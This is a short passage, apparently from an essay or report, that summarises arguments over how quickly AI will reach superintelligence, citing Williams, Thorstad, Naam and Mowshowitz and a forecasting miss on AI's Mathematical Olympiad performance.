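The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that superintelligence will remake the world within a few years. He argues partly that such enormous changes are rare, so the evidence for one should be very strong. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects more specifically that leading defences of the hypothesis rest on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported.

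Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks none of their arguments is conclusive. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction.

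That is a fair description of Naam, who disputes how soon and how far AI will improve itself but agrees that it is already doing so. Speed still matters a great deal, because three more years would give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to pass laws. Mowshowitz advises people to prepare for both possibilities. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer.
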